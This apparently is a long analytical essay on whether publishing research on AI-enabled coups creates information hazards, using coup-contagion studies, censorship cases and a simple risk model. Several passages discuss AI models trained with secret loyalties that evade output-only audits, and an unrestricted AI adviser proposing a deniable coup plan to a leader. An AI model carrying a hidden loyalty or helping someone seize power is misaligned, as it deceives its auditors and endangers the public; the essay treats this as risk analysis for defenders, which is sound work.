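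The government continued even after the contents were widely known because, as the National Archives' *The Spycatcher affair* explains, officials wanted to uphold intelligence officers' lifelong duty of confidentiality and thought that giving in would amount to abandoning it. An AI company might reason the same way about a former employee who described its missing safeguards. It could be defending a sound legal principle and still draw far more attention to the missing safeguards than the employee had.

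*Spycatcher* is famous because the ban on it failed, which makes it poor evidence about bans in general. Measurements across many books are more informative. Library Journal's *Book Bans in American Libraries* summarises research on library loans in 38 US states from January 2021 to June 2022, which focused on the 25 titles that school districts and city libraries banned most often. After a ban, loans of these books rose by an average of 12% compared with similar unbanned books, and they also rose in states without bans. But those 25 were the titles most likely to make the news. The full data set contained 468 titles, and four-fifths of these had been banned only as part of a long list. The 12% figure is therefore weak evidence about such obscure books, which may have lost readers.

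*How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, examines the Chinese government's blocking of Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong. The case shows something different from censorship backfiring, though it is often treated as another example of it. Hobbs and Roberts combined 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with locations in mainland China, from the weeks before and after the block, with data on app downloads, Twitter posts and visits to Wikipedia pages. They used Hong Kong, where nothing was blocked, for comparison.

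The block reduced the average number of people in the sample who posted on Instagram each day from 6,368 to 3,376. The remaining 53% were using virtual private networks (VPNs), which get round the block by routing a connection through another country. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. The VPNs also let these people visit other sites that the government had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts on the mainland increased more than sixfold on the day of the block, with no similar jump in Hong Kong. Wikipedia pages on forbidden subjects received about 160,000 extra views, and some of the largest increases were for pages on the Tiananmen Square crackdown and China's leaders.

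Hobbs and Roberts call this a *gateway effect* and distinguish it from the *Streisand effect*, in which censorship makes people want the censored material itself. Instagram's users mostly wanted to keep using Instagram and found political material incidentally. Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect mainly when censorship is sudden, when people have no good substitute for what they have lost, and when the authorities are unlikely to punish them for evading it.

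The gateway effect hardly applies to an analysis of power grabs, which does not have millions of daily users who would learn new technical skills to keep reading it. The *Spycatcher* and library cases are closer, since both involve conspicuous attempts to restrict something already available. They are a good reason not to demand the withdrawal of a published paper, but a much weaker reason not to cut a paragraph from a draft, because nobody outside the project need notice the cut. Hobbs and Roberts acknowledge that most research finds censorship reduces access to information, and Roberts's own work suggests that small obstacles are especially effective when people don't notice them. A reader can still learn something from a gap where they expected to find material, as Flerov did from the physics journals, but few readers have such definite expectations of an essay about coups.

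### What authors can vary

Authors who can't remove an attention hazard can still affect its size and whom it reaches. Their choice of venue matters most for whether someone thinks of a route to a power grab. A machine-learning conference attracts people who can build tests for hidden loyalties, but few legislators or procurement officers, who are more likely to be unaware of the problem. A popular podcast may reach both those officials and opportunists. An article in a trade journal for procurement officers would be less exciting than either, but might do more good per reader.

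Many people see only the title. Kwon and colleagues called their paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, which signals concern but also suggests that defenders can do something about it. One heading in the transcript of Davidson's interview reads "How AI enables tiny groups to seize power", but he had argued only that AI could do so at some point, perhaps in the next few years. The heading presents his forecast as fact, so anyone skimming the page would overestimate what was possible at the time.

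Emphasis affects how likely readers think an attempt is to succeed. Al-Zawahiri remembered hearing that the weapons were easy to make, which was the least accurate part of the warnings and the part defenders least needed. An author writing about power grabs can explain how serious a successful one would be without stressing how easy it would be, and can honestly describe what would make one fail. But Kwon and colleagues cannot persuade anyone to develop better audits without admitting that existing ones can miss a secret loyalty. They also call the threat "neglected", which attracts researchers who want to work where few others do, but a plotter would also learn from it that few people are looking. The claim of neglect could instead go in a grant application or an email to a potential colleague, where it would recruit almost as well.

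Ranking the routes helps a plotter more in a long document than in a short one. If an author lists 5 routes unranked and 2 would work, then under the search model a plotter investigates an average of 2 routes to find one that works, and putting a workable route first saves only one investigation. In a catalogue of 50 routes with 2 that work, the average is 17, so a good ranking could save 16. Defenders also need priorities, but for safeguards, and a safeguard may deserve to come first because it is cheap or because it blocks several routes. An author can publish the order of safeguards and share the ranking of routes only with people who have to test the defences. A plotter who tried to infer the ranking of routes from the list of safeguards would then have trouble telling the most dangerous routes from the ones that are merely cheapest to close.

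## Hazards from example, expectation and temptation

An author who edits a paper to reduce data, idea and attention hazards considers what readers will learn from it. Risks also arise when people imitate those who have succeeded, adjust to what they expect others to do, or give in to temptation. Five such risks that Bostrom names bear on research into power grabs: template, norm, unveiling, temptation and evocation hazards.

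Template and evocation are modes of information transfer, like data, ideas and attention. Norm, unveiling and temptation hazards are kinds of harm, and even a general idea or a reminder could cause any of them. A paper that contains nothing useful to a plotter might still make officials trust each other less.

Political scientists have tested whether coups and repressive laws spread from country to country, and have asked plotters what influenced them. But nobody seems to have studied whether an analysis of power grabs has ever weakened support for safeguards or tempted anyone to attempt one, so the arguments about unveiling, temptation and evocation are conjecture.

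### Whether coups spread by example

A *template hazard* is a risk from giving people something to imitate. Bostrom's examples are a firm's way of organising itself, which a competitor may copy, and a bad role model. For a would-be ruler, the obvious template is a ruler who has succeeded. That ruler's career shows that a method worked and what its drawbacks were, which no forecast can do. If plotters learn mainly from such examples, research papers add less to the risk.

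In 1975 Richard Li and William Thompson used worldwide data to test whether coups are contagious, and concluded that a coup in one country made others in the region more likely. Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, object that this test could not separate contagion from shared causes. Suppose coups are ten times as common in Latin America as in Europe. A coup in Latin America is then ten times as likely as one in Europe to be followed soon by another in the same region, even if no plotter pays attention to neighbouring countries.

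Miller and colleagues used records of 448 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 221 succeeded. All their models adjusted for region and for change over time. Many other choices were debatable, so they ran every combination of them, a method called extreme bounds analysis. They varied, for example, whether to control for income and how far back to count foreign coups (one, two, five or ten years). They also tried seven ways of deciding which countries might influence each other, including shared borders, alliances, trade and a common language.

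Of nearly 1.2 million estimates, only 2.1% showed a statistically significant increase in coup attempts after coups elsewhere. A standard test would show such an increase by chance about 2.5% of the time, though the comparison is rough because the estimates share the same data. Similar tests did find that protests, strikes and transitions to democracy spread. Miller and colleagues think coups differ because officers already know how to use force and can talk to each other directly, while ordinary citizens may need an example to see what is possible and when to act.

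Some researchers think tests like this miss slow imitation. In Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021), the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Salah Ben Hammou point to the Free Officers, who took power in Egypt in 1952. That coup probably inspired others in Iraq six years later, Yemen ten years later and Libya seventeen years later, after Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser had become a hero across the region. Even the ten-year window that Miller and colleagues used would miss Libya. Powell and Ben Hammou also doubt that recent plotters have copied each other's tactics. They suggest that plotters have instead learned that other countries are unlikely to punish them much.

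Interviews support the negative result. The political scientist Naunihal Singh (2022), in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, reports that West African officers who had plotted coups knew about coups abroad but did not consider them relevant to their own plans. He wrote after a year in which six coups succeeded, three failed, and the UN secretary-general warned of an epidemic. All eight countries had long histories of coups, so their officers had examples at home. A country's own coups do seem to matter. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, ran more than three million models on data from up to 164 countries and found that previous coups were among the few robust predictors of new ones.

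If real coups in neighbouring countries have so little effect on officers, a paper about hypothetical ones probably has even less. But this may not be true of everyone who could attempt an AI-enabled coup. The head of an AI company usually has no experience of commanding troops, and in that respect is more like the citizens who learn from foreign protests than the officers who ignore foreign coups. There is also no AI-enabled coup to imitate yet. The first successful one would be a far better template than any paper, and nobody could keep it secret.

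### How governments copy each other's laws

Entrenchment offers better evidence of imitation because it often happens through legislation, and researchers can compare the texts of laws. *Illiberal Norm Diffusion* (Glasius, Schalk and de Lange, 2020) examines eleven kinds of legal restriction on non-governmental organisations (NGOs), such as charities and human rights groups, in 96 countries from 1992 to 2016. The restrictions include burdensome registration and limits on foreign funding. The average number of restrictions per country rose at least fourfold in countries that were not full democracies, and from about 0.5 to 1.5 in the democracies studied.

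Glasius and colleagues tested whether governments restrict NGOs because mass protests in nearby countries frighten them or because nearby governments have already done so. They found almost no support for the first explanation and consistent support for the second. A country had about twice as many restrictions the following year when the average number elsewhere in its region was higher by one, after adjusting for protests at home, type of government and other factors. When they defined neighbours by distance instead of by region, the figure fell to one and a half times.

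These regressions adjust for the year but apparently not for each region's general tendency to restrict NGOs, so a shared cause could explain part of the result. Miller and colleagues warned about this weakness. *Contentions over World Culture*, a study of more than 60 countries that limited foreign funding of NGOs, attributes the laws partly to wider global and cultural change, which would be one such shared cause.

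The wording of the laws is much harder to explain without imitation. Glasius and colleagues read 26 restrictive laws from the Middle East and Africa and found that 20 had provisions closely resembling those elsewhere. In 1989, for example, Bahrain banned associations from receiving foreign money and required permission to send money abroad, with an exception for books and leaflets. Oman adopted the same ban, requirement and exception in 2000, and Qatar, Dubai and the United Arab Emirates followed. Yemen's rules of 2001 take foreign organisations through the same five steps as Egypt's law of 2002, with the same deadlines. Yemen had probably copied an almost identical law that Egypt's parliament passed in 1999, which was no longer in force because a court had struck it down on procedural grounds.

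Drafters combined foreign provisions with local ones, and no government copied a whole law. They generally preferred measures that looked bureaucratic. Burdensome registration was the most common restriction, in 61% of the countries, and a complete ban on foreign funding was one of the rarest. Glasius and colleagues infer that governments look to their neighbours partly to learn how much they can repress without damaging their reputations.

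Similar wording in different countries' laws does not always show that rulers are learning repression from each other. *Authoritarian legal harmonization in the post-Soviet space* (Lemon and Antonov, 2020) concludes that authoritarian governments in the former Soviet Union have learned from one another's laws on protest, civil society and political participation. But according to Fergana's *40% of Kyrgyz draft laws copy and paste from Russian legislation*, a former member of Kyrgyzstan's parliament defended the copying by saying that both countries belong to an economic union, which he thought required identical laws. Much of the copying the journalists counted may have had nothing to do with repression.

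Even so, the NGO laws are the best available evidence that rulers who want to entrench themselves learn from other rulers. A neighbour's law provides wording that has survived in practice, evidence about the international reaction, and the excuse that other countries do the same. A paper on entrenchment provides none of these. Researchers who collect such laws could make copying slightly easier. Glasius and colleagues relied on an online library run by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which is on the side of the NGOs, and a ministry's lawyers could use it too. But the laws were already public, and the collection helps people who want to resist the next one. For example, a Kenyan lawyer who had read the Ugandan and Ethiopian laws of 2008 and 2009 could have predicted much of what Kenya adopted in 2013.

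The same process could spread laws about AI. If one government gave its leader personal control over the AI systems that enforce the law, and suffered no consequences, others would have an example to follow.

### What officers expect of each other

A *norm hazard* is a risk that information will disrupt the shared expectations that a useful social norm depends on. Bostrom's example is corruption. People do best by following the rules if their society is honest, but not if it is corrupt, so accurate news that corruption is spreading can spread it further. Coups may work similarly, because they depend heavily on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do.

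Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that a coup is a *coordination game*, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. He developed this account from 300 hours of interviews with participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana, and from data on 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. Most officers want to avoid being on the losing side and fear a civil war within the army, so they tend to back whichever side they think will win, even if they would prefer the other. A coup succeeds when enough officers believe it has already succeeded. A review in Australian Outlook describes the plotters' task as bluffing senior officers into thinking that most of the army has defected.

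A simple model shows how expectations can outweigh preferences. Suppose an officer loses *L* by ending up on the losing side, whichever side that is, and pays an extra cost *c* for joining a coup, because of loyalty to the government or respect for the law. If the officer thinks the coup has a probability *p* of success, joining costs *c* + (1 − *p*)*L* on average and staying loyal costs *pL*. The officer joins if

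*p* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*L*).

For example, if *c* is a fifth of *L*, the officer joins once the coup seems more than 60% likely to succeed. The officer's own preference about the outcome hardly matters, because one person's choice rarely decides it.

In principle, a paper that officers read years earlier could affect this calculation. Suppose they would normally give a new coup a 10% chance of success, and what they see and hear on the day multiplies the odds by ten. Their estimate rises to about 53%, and they stay loyal. But if research had already persuaded them to double their initial odds, the same events would raise their estimate to about 69%, and they would join.

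However, this would only happen if many officers believed the research and expected each other to believe it. That seems unlikely for a paper most of them have never heard of. Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016) quotes Singh's conclusion that there is no reason to think plotters hesitate when the public is against them. If neither public opinion nor coups in neighbouring countries change officers' calculations much, an essay by outsiders probably won't. The two influences on their expectations that the evidence supports are signals during the attempt and their own country's history. Singh thinks past coups matter partly because officers who remember a successful one expect their colleagues to support the next. None of his evidence directly concerns research papers, so the claim that they would have little influence is an inference.

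AI could remove the coordination problem. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson uses Singh's theory to explain how a minority of an army can win if the majority does not know that it is a majority. Machines that had replaced soldiers would have no fear of choosing the losing side. Their behaviour in a crisis would depend on how their developers had trained them, and a published claim about whether coups are feasible would not change it. Only the expectations of the much smaller group of people who control the machines would then matter.

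Research might also affect the international norm against coups. According to Naunihal Singh, Western governments and allied organisations condemned fewer than 30% of coups between 1975 and 1989, but every one between 2005 and 2009. Coup attempts fell from about nine a year during the Cold War to 3.7 a year afterwards, and the threat of sanctions probably explains part of this decline. Successful plotters have also been three times as likely to deny that they carried out a coup since the Cold War. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh treats this as some of the best evidence for the norm, because people who have just taken power could justify themselves however they liked.

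Singh says that the norm against coups has weakened, and he blames inconsistent enforcement and the rise of governments that don't share it. The US State Department, for example, declined to classify the military takeovers in Egypt in 2013 and Chad in 2021 as coups, a label that would have required it to cut off aid. A paper that warns against coups also condemns them, so it is more likely to strengthen the norm than to weaken it. But a paper that presented AI-enabled coups as inevitable might weaken it, because people have less reason to uphold a norm if they expect everyone else to abandon it.

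### The fear that somebody else will move first

Expectations could do more harm among leaders than among officers. A leader who believes a rival could seize power may act first, even without wanting to rule alone.

Suppose a leader values the present arrangement at *V*, expects a lower value *M* from moving first, and would lose everything if a rival did so. If the rival has a probability *q* of moving, waiting is worth (1 − *q*)*V*. The leader does better to move if

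*q* > 1 − *M*/*V*.

If moving first is worth 60% as much as the present arrangement, the leader should move once the risk from the rival exceeds 40%. The rival can make the same calculation about the leader, so each may come to fear the other mainly because the other is afraid. Research that raises both sides' estimates of the risk could start this process.

Davidson and colleagues argue that certain people *could* seize power, not that they will, but a frightened reader may overlook the difference. Safeguards that bind everyone, however, lower *q* for both sides, so an analysis that leads to them could calm the rivalry it describes. The dangerous period would be after leaders accepted the warning but before anyone acted on the recommendations.

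Leaders react to coups elsewhere. Miller and colleagues found that after coups in their region, governments tended to divide their armies into more separate organisations, which makes it harder for plotters to coordinate. Powell and Ben Hammou cite data showing that arrests for alleged coup plotting increase after attempts in neighbouring countries. After the Egyptian coup of 1952, for example, Jordan arrested several people on charges that may have been false. A warning can therefore give a ruler a pretext for entrenchment. But these leaders were reacting to real attempts. There is no comparable evidence that they react to research papers, and no evidence that a leader has seized power because a paper described what a rival might do.

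A government could respond to warnings about company executives by taking control of AI development itself. That might prevent a coup by an executive, but it would give a head of state the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues also fear. They recommend that governments centralise AI development only if they need to in order to reduce other risks, and that any plan for a single project include protection against coups. A minister who read only the warning about executives would miss this advice.

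### Telling people who is likely to win

An *unveiling hazard* is a risk that information will destroy support for a market or a policy by revealing who would benefit from abandoning it. The veil is like the "veil of ignorance" in the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. People buy insurance, for example, because they don't know who will need it. Bostrom suggests that elites might lose interest in a social safety net if they could be certain that neither they nor their descendants would ever need it.

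Davidson and colleagues rely on the same idea when they argue that even powerful leaders should support safeguards against AI-enabled coups. But they begin the summary that ends with this argument by naming the groups most likely to stage a coup, including the leaders of frontier AI projects. In the report's introduction, they also identify the United States as the country currently at the frontier. Identifying the likely winners more precisely gives those people less reason to support the recommended safeguards.

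Suppose that, without safeguards, one of ten people will end up able to seize power. The winner would gain *G*, and each of the others would lose *L*. Someone with a probability *p* of being the winner favours safeguards if the expected loss is greater than the expected gain:

(1 − *p*)*L* > *pG*, or equivalently *p* < *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If the loss is half the size of the gain, anyone with less than a one-in-three chance favours safeguards. At first, each of the ten people has a 10% chance, so they all favour safeguards. Then an analysis convinces everybody that one of them has a 60% chance. That person no longer wants safeguards. The other nine people's chances fall to about 4% each, so they want safeguards more than before.

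The main reply to the worry about unveiling is that an analysis that names the likely winner also gives the likely losers a reason to act, and there are more of them. This reply is persuasive if the losers can still impose safeguards without the winner's consent. It is weaker if the likely winner already runs the government that would have to pass the law. The losers might also join the winner, as Singh's officers do when they back the side they expect to succeed, and ministers or investors could do the same. A forecast is therefore more likely to produce a coalition for safeguards if it is published early, while several people still have a realistic chance of winning, than if it is published when the outcome looks settled.

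The Forethought report probably does little to reduce uncertainty about who would come out ahead. It names categories of people, and the rivals within each category can't be sure which of them would win. The head of a leading AI company also knows more about the company's position than any outside author does. Outsiders are the most likely to learn something about their prospects, and they would mostly learn that they are likely to lose. An analysis that ranked companies or named individuals would remove more uncertainty, but if one company visibly pulled ahead of its competitors, that would remove it without any analysis.

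### Temptation and vivid scenarios

A *temptation hazard* is a risk that information will tempt people to act against their own better judgement. Bostrom gives the example of a recovering alcoholic who reads a vivid description of a fine wine. The alcoholic already knows that wine exists and how to get it, but has been trying not to think about it. A president who sincerely intends to leave office at the end of a term could be in a similar position. A temptation hazard therefore differs from an attention hazard involving a committed adversary, who is glad to have a promising method pointed out.

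An *evocation hazard* comes from how information is presented. A vivid account may arouse feelings that a dry account of the same events would not. The two hazards can combine, since a story can let readers imagine having power in a way that a list of risk factors doesn't.

The best evidence for this kind of effect concerns suicide. Bostrom describes a wave of suicides among young men after Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, and cites several later studies that link media reports of prominent suicides to further deaths. A coup is a different kind of act, because somebody planning one today needs accomplices and usually months of preparation, which gives an impulse time to fade and other people time to object. If AI systems could replace the accomplices, a leader might act on an impulse much sooner. No study shows that stories about coups produce such impulses.

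Whether a scenario is tempting probably depends on what it describes vividly. Davidson and colleagues illustrate the risk of singular loyalty with three short scenarios, set in an AI company, an army and a government. In the first, engineers ask for stronger ethical limits on an AI system, and managers refuse because the limits would reduce productivity. All three scenarios show ordinary decisions that would make a coup easier later, and none describes anyone enjoying power. They seem more likely to help an engineer or official recognise such a decision than to tempt a ruler. A story told from the usurper's point of view, with a triumphant ending, would be riskier and teach defenders little more.

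An experiment could compare how people respond to the same analysis written as a story and as dry prose. It would be easy to run with students but almost impossible with heads of government, whose reactions matter most. Asking plotters afterwards wouldn't settle the question either. Singh interviewed coup participants for around six hours each and spoke to people who knew them, but still could not establish their motives. Some convinced him that they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic. He later learned that they had started plotting, or at least considering a coup, years earlier, when the situation was very different.

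## Which hazard carries the risk, actor by actor

Every precaution has drawbacks, so an author needs to know which hazard to worry about most. The danger from an analysis of power grabs could come mainly from its operational detail, from the bare idea, or from the attention it attracts. But if the people who would like to seize power lack only access and opportunity, none of these hazards makes much difference to what they do.

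Nobody seems to have ranked data, idea and attention hazards for power grabs, though several people have taken positions that suggest a ranking. A co-author of the secret loyalties agenda would report on secretly loyal models without explaining how to make them, so he or she presumably worries most about data hazards. Szilard treated an idea as the main danger when he asked other physicists not to publish on chain reactions. Bostrom makes the general case for taking attention hazards seriously but does not claim they are the largest.

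Davidson and colleagues come closest to the view that access is what matters. All three of their risk factors concern what a usurper controls rather than what the usurper knows. Davidson's rough estimate in his AXRP interview has the same emphasis. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, which he called "very made up". He got there by imagining two uncertain steps of about 40% each, roughly whether somebody powerful would do something so egregious and whether it would work. Together these give 16%, and he thought the true figure might be higher because a coup could come from either a company or the government. He included no step for whether the idea would occur to anyone, but he was not discussing publication, so this is only a hint about what he would say on that subject.

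### A model with invented numbers

The hazards are easier to compare if the risk from one actor is the product of three chances:

risk = *c* × *w* × *s*

Here *c* is the chance that the actor considers a route to power, *w* is the chance that they attempt it if they consider it, and *s* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Ideas and attention mainly raise *c*, operational detail raises *s*, and better defences lower *s*. The model is illustrative, and the numbers below are invented.

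Suppose the route is a secret loyalty and only two people could attempt it. One is a technical insider at an AI company, who has probably thought of it already, as the asymmetry argument for publication assumes. The other is an opportunistic political leader who knows little about AI. Suppose also that publication raises the insider's *c* from 0.9 to 0.95 and the leader's from 0.2 to 0.4.

| | Before publication | After publication, same defences | After publication, *s* cut by a fifth |
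|---|---|---|---|
| Technical insider | 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.0027 | 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00285 | 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.24 = 0.00228 |
| Opportunistic leader | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0002 | 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0004 | 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.00032 |
| Total | 0.0029 | 0.00325 | 0.0026 |

Without better defences, publication raises the total risk by about 12%. If it also leads to defences that cut both people's chance of success by a fifth, the total ends up about 10% lower than before publication. The risk from the leader is still 60% higher, though, so the added risk may fall on people who don't share the benefit. A country that has an opportunistic leader but no leading AI company might suffer most of the harm.

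To find how much defences must improve for one actor, let *c*₀ and *c*₁ be the values of *c* before and after publication, and *d* the fraction by which defences cut *s*. The risk stays the same when

*c*₀ × *w* × *s* = *c*₁ × *w* × *s* × (1 − *d*), so *d* = 1 − *c*₀/*c*₁.

The break-even cut is about 5% for the insider, about 50% for the leader, and about 11% for both together. If publication reached everybody, *c*₁ would be 1 and the formula would reduce to the earlier rule for attention hazards, *d* > *u*.

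Davidson told AXRP that he prefers milder terms in many settings because talk of coups sounds extreme and seems to accuse particular people. His examples were "system integrity" for preventing secret loyalties and "checks and balances" for preventing executive coups. If the milder wording raised the leader's *c* only to 0.25, it would also lower the break-even cut for the leader from 50% to 20%. However, legislators might also find the milder wording less alarming and do less.

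### Assumptions that reverse the result

The example has one insider and one leader. Together, publication and better defences lower the risk from each insider by 0.00042 and raise the risk from each leader by 0.00012, so total risk rises if there are more than 3.5 such leaders for every insider. Nobody knows the real ratio. AI companies have many technical staff, but probably only a few could alter an important model without a colleague noticing.

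The example also gives the leader only a 10% chance of succeeding. If that chance were above 35%, the increase in the leader's risk would outweigh the fall in the insider's. Davidson thinks that a head of state faces a much lower technical hurdle than an AI company does, which could mean a higher chance, but he was comparing different routes. A head of state can openly demand obedient AI systems. Davidson called that strategy "quite obvious", so *c* is probably high for it already. Publication is most dangerous when a route would work well and few of the people able to use it have considered it.

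Operational detail could also reverse the result. If the paper contained enough to raise everyone's chance of success by a fifth, this would almost cancel the effect of the better defences (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96), and the total would be about 8% higher than before publication.

The weakest assumption may be that *w* stays at 1%. If it rose to 1.12% for both people, the benefit of better defences would disappear. If it rose only for the leader, it would have to almost double to cancel that benefit. A warning could raise *w* by making a route sound easy, as al-Zawahiri recalled American warnings had done, or by making a leader afraid that a rival would move first.

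Research could also lower *w*. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that an executive who had created a secretly loyal AI ought to wonder whether it secretly had goals of its own. Even a 5% chance of that might deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced, because a company willing to sell the system has already accepted much of this risk. But he conceded that a plotter would probably want to get the AI into the armed forces faster than caution allowed, so a real fear of misalignment would help deter them. Publishing evidence that AI systems can deceive their makers might therefore discourage a few executives.

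Davidson also suggested that AI companies send copies of their models to a secure third party, so that somebody could test an old model with methods invented years later. Those tests might reveal a secret loyalty that passed every audit today, and identify who put it there. That risk is a reason not to attempt one, so the safeguard would lower *w* even if it never caught anyone.

Publication is also far from certain to lead to defences good enough to cut *s* by a fifth. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) says that AI researchers borrowed the case for disclosure from computer security, where a warning often leads quickly to a fix. It argues that AI research may not favour defenders in the same way. Power grabs seem even harder to defend against, since the fix may be a law that the most dangerous reader can veto.

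Defenders also need access to the systems they check. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The team that could only question the model failed, while those that could examine its training data succeeded. A government may hire auditors because of a paper, but the auditors will achieve little if the company shows them only the finished model.

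The defences must work against insiders in particular. If they cut only the leader's chance of success, publication raises the total to 0.00317.

### If most usurpers are opportunists

Davidson and colleagues suspect that many potential usurpers are opportunists, so they are hopeful that safeguards could prevent most coup attempts even if a determined person could remove them.

They give the example of a leader who has never considered a coup and consults a very capable AI system with few safety restrictions. The system points out that seizing power would be the best way to achieve the leader's aims, and offers a plan that lets the leader plausibly deny serious wrongdoing. Without access to the system, the leader might never have thought of a coup, so in the model's terms, restricting access would have lowered *c*.

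For an opportunist, *w* also depends on *s*, or at least on what the opportunist believes *s* to be. Suppose that *w* is proportional to *s* and that the opportunist judges *s* correctly. A cut in *s* then counts twice, and the break-even condition becomes

(1 − *d*)² = *c*₀/*c*₁.

The leader's break-even cut falls from 50% to about 29%, and the insider's from about 5% to less than 3%. A safeguard could have an even larger effect on someone with a firm threshold. If a person would attempt a coup only with at least a 25% chance of success, defences that cut the chance by a fifth, from 30% to 24%, would prevent the attempt.

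Safeguards only deter opportunists who know about them, however. A secret audit may stop an attempt but won't discourage anyone from making one. Publicising good defences therefore helps with deterrence, but the same article may also publicise weak defences, which has no such benefit.

Opportunism also makes salience more important. For a committed plotter, *c* is already close to 1. An opportunist may not have considered even the obvious routes, and is more likely to try one that sounds promising. If the person with the 25% threshold believed the chance of success was 24%, a paper that raised this estimate to 30% could lead them to make an attempt, even if the paper was wrong. The assumption of opportunism, which makes Davidson and colleagues hopeful about modest safeguards, is therefore also a reason for authors to be careful about what they emphasize.

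It is unclear how much weight to put on the assumption. Davidson and colleagues say only that many actors *might* be opportunistic, and present no data on how many are. Singh's interviews with coup participants provide some evidence against it, since a few who claimed to have reacted to recent events had been considering a coup for years. But they were army officers in a country with a history of coups, and an AI executive probably hasn't spent years considering a power grab.

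Davidson thinks it quite likely that company leaders will try to increase their own power a little, given the chance. In the AXRP interview he gave the example of Musk, who he said was altering Grok's instructions to make it promote political views Musk liked. This is far less extreme than a coup, and Davidson thought many executives might be unwilling to go as far as creating a secret loyalty. An opportunist who takes one small step at a time may never have to decide whether to take one that large.

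### Access as the bottleneck

Arms manufacturers know a great deal about weapons and have plenty of them, yet Davidson told AXRP that he knew of none that had used its own products to seize power. He explained that a manufacturer would need soldiers to use the weapons, and those soldiers are trained by the army and committed to the rule of law. He added that several suppliers would all have to conspire. He did not suggest that the manufacturers had failed to think of it.

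A coup can take very few people. Davidson and colleagues cite one by 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and another by 10 soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Ten civilians with the same plan would probably have achieved nothing, because no soldier would have believed that the army was behind them.

Access matters just as much for AI. When Davidson spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2025, the chips needed to develop a frontier system cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and any of the hundreds of people involved might have reported tampering. Making a small secretly loyal model is much easier. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, people can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download, and these loyalties can evade audits that look only at a model's outputs. But a hobbyist who did this would still have to persuade a military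 to use the model.

The people who might attempt an AI-enabled power grab differ in important ways from those who might use biological weapons to kill everyone. Davidson pointed out that very few people want to kill everyone, and that those who do have few resources, so society can try to keep dangerous capabilities away from them. But many people want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI as part of their jobs. Withholding a paper from the public doesn't affect their access to that AI.

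In the model, actors without access have a very low *s*. If an outsider has a one-in-a-million chance of success, doubling their *c* adds almost nothing to the total. The access view is therefore convincing for outsiders. It is less useful for judging how a paper affects people who already have access, because it is still uncertain whether they will consider a coup and whether they will then attempt one.

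Access also changes over time. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, frontier models now serve millions of military personnel on classified networks, support operational targeting and increasingly automate the development of their successors. Each new use gives whoever controls the models another opportunity for a power grab.

Restricting access is an incomplete answer because somebody has to decide who gets it. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* treats Glasswing, a project in which Anthropic strengthened the defences of critical organisations before deploying a model with much better cyber capabilities, as a useful precedent. But it warns that this approach leaves a small number of private actors to decide who can use strategically important technology and who can prepare for attacks. People outside the company can challenge such decisions only if they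 understand why the decisions matter, so publication can affect access as well as *c*.

### How the actors compare

The table gives a rough judgement of what limits each kind of actor, which hazard from publication matters most for that actor, and what an AI adviser would change. An AI adviser here means a system that is capable of expert political and technical strategy and willing to help.

| Actor | Coup | Entrenchment | Effect of AI advisers |
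|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of state | Human soldiers may refuse to help. The open routes are obvious, so the main hazard is attention. | Courts, legislatures and elections stand in the way. Ideas and legal detail could both help. | Find political and legal openings, so published ideas matter less. |
| AI executives | They have the technology but need to hide its loyalty and get it into the armed forces. Detail about weak audits matters most. | They can gain influence in small steps. The main hazard is attention. | They get the best advice first, perhaps with the fewest restrictions. |
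| Military officers | They need other officers to join or stand aside. Publication adds little, except possibly the idea of using AI. | They usually support a ruler's entrenchment and do not lead it. Publication adds little. | Explain unfamiliar technology but can't guarantee colleagues' support. |
| Foreign states | They need somebody inside. Unpublished facts about institutions matter most. | They can help an ally who is already in office. Publication adds little. | Supply technical detail but not a trusted insider. |
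| Outsiders | They lack access, so no hazard matters much. | They lack office, so no hazard matters much. | More of them consider a coup, but few become able to carry one out. |

A head of state has the easiest start because they don't need a brilliant AI strategist to demand obedient military AI. In the AXRP interview, Davidson said this kind of risk was very large in countries that were already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, because their leaders were perhaps halfway or more through the process. Other countries could refuse to sell them powerful AI, but he expected this would only delay the problem until China developed its own and sold it to other autocracies.

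An executive who wants an AI system to be secretly loyal to them needs that loyalty to survive tests by customers, employees and auditors, whose methods the executive can't fully predict. Davidson pointed out that an army would use hundreds of specialised systems in complicated combinations, rather than put one company's chatbot in charge of its weapons, and that other people would review the designs. Bringing all of those systems under hidden control might be impossible. Because so much depends on what reviewers can detect, a leaked list of audits that missed secret loyalties would help an executive more than another essay on why such loyalties are dangerous.

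Officers command forces but may know little about AI, and automation could reduce their importance. Davidson thought people involved in buying military AI and setting up its software might have more opportunity to change its loyalties than the commanders who use it. Few of these people would appear on a list of likely coup plotters, and the idea might be new to some of them.

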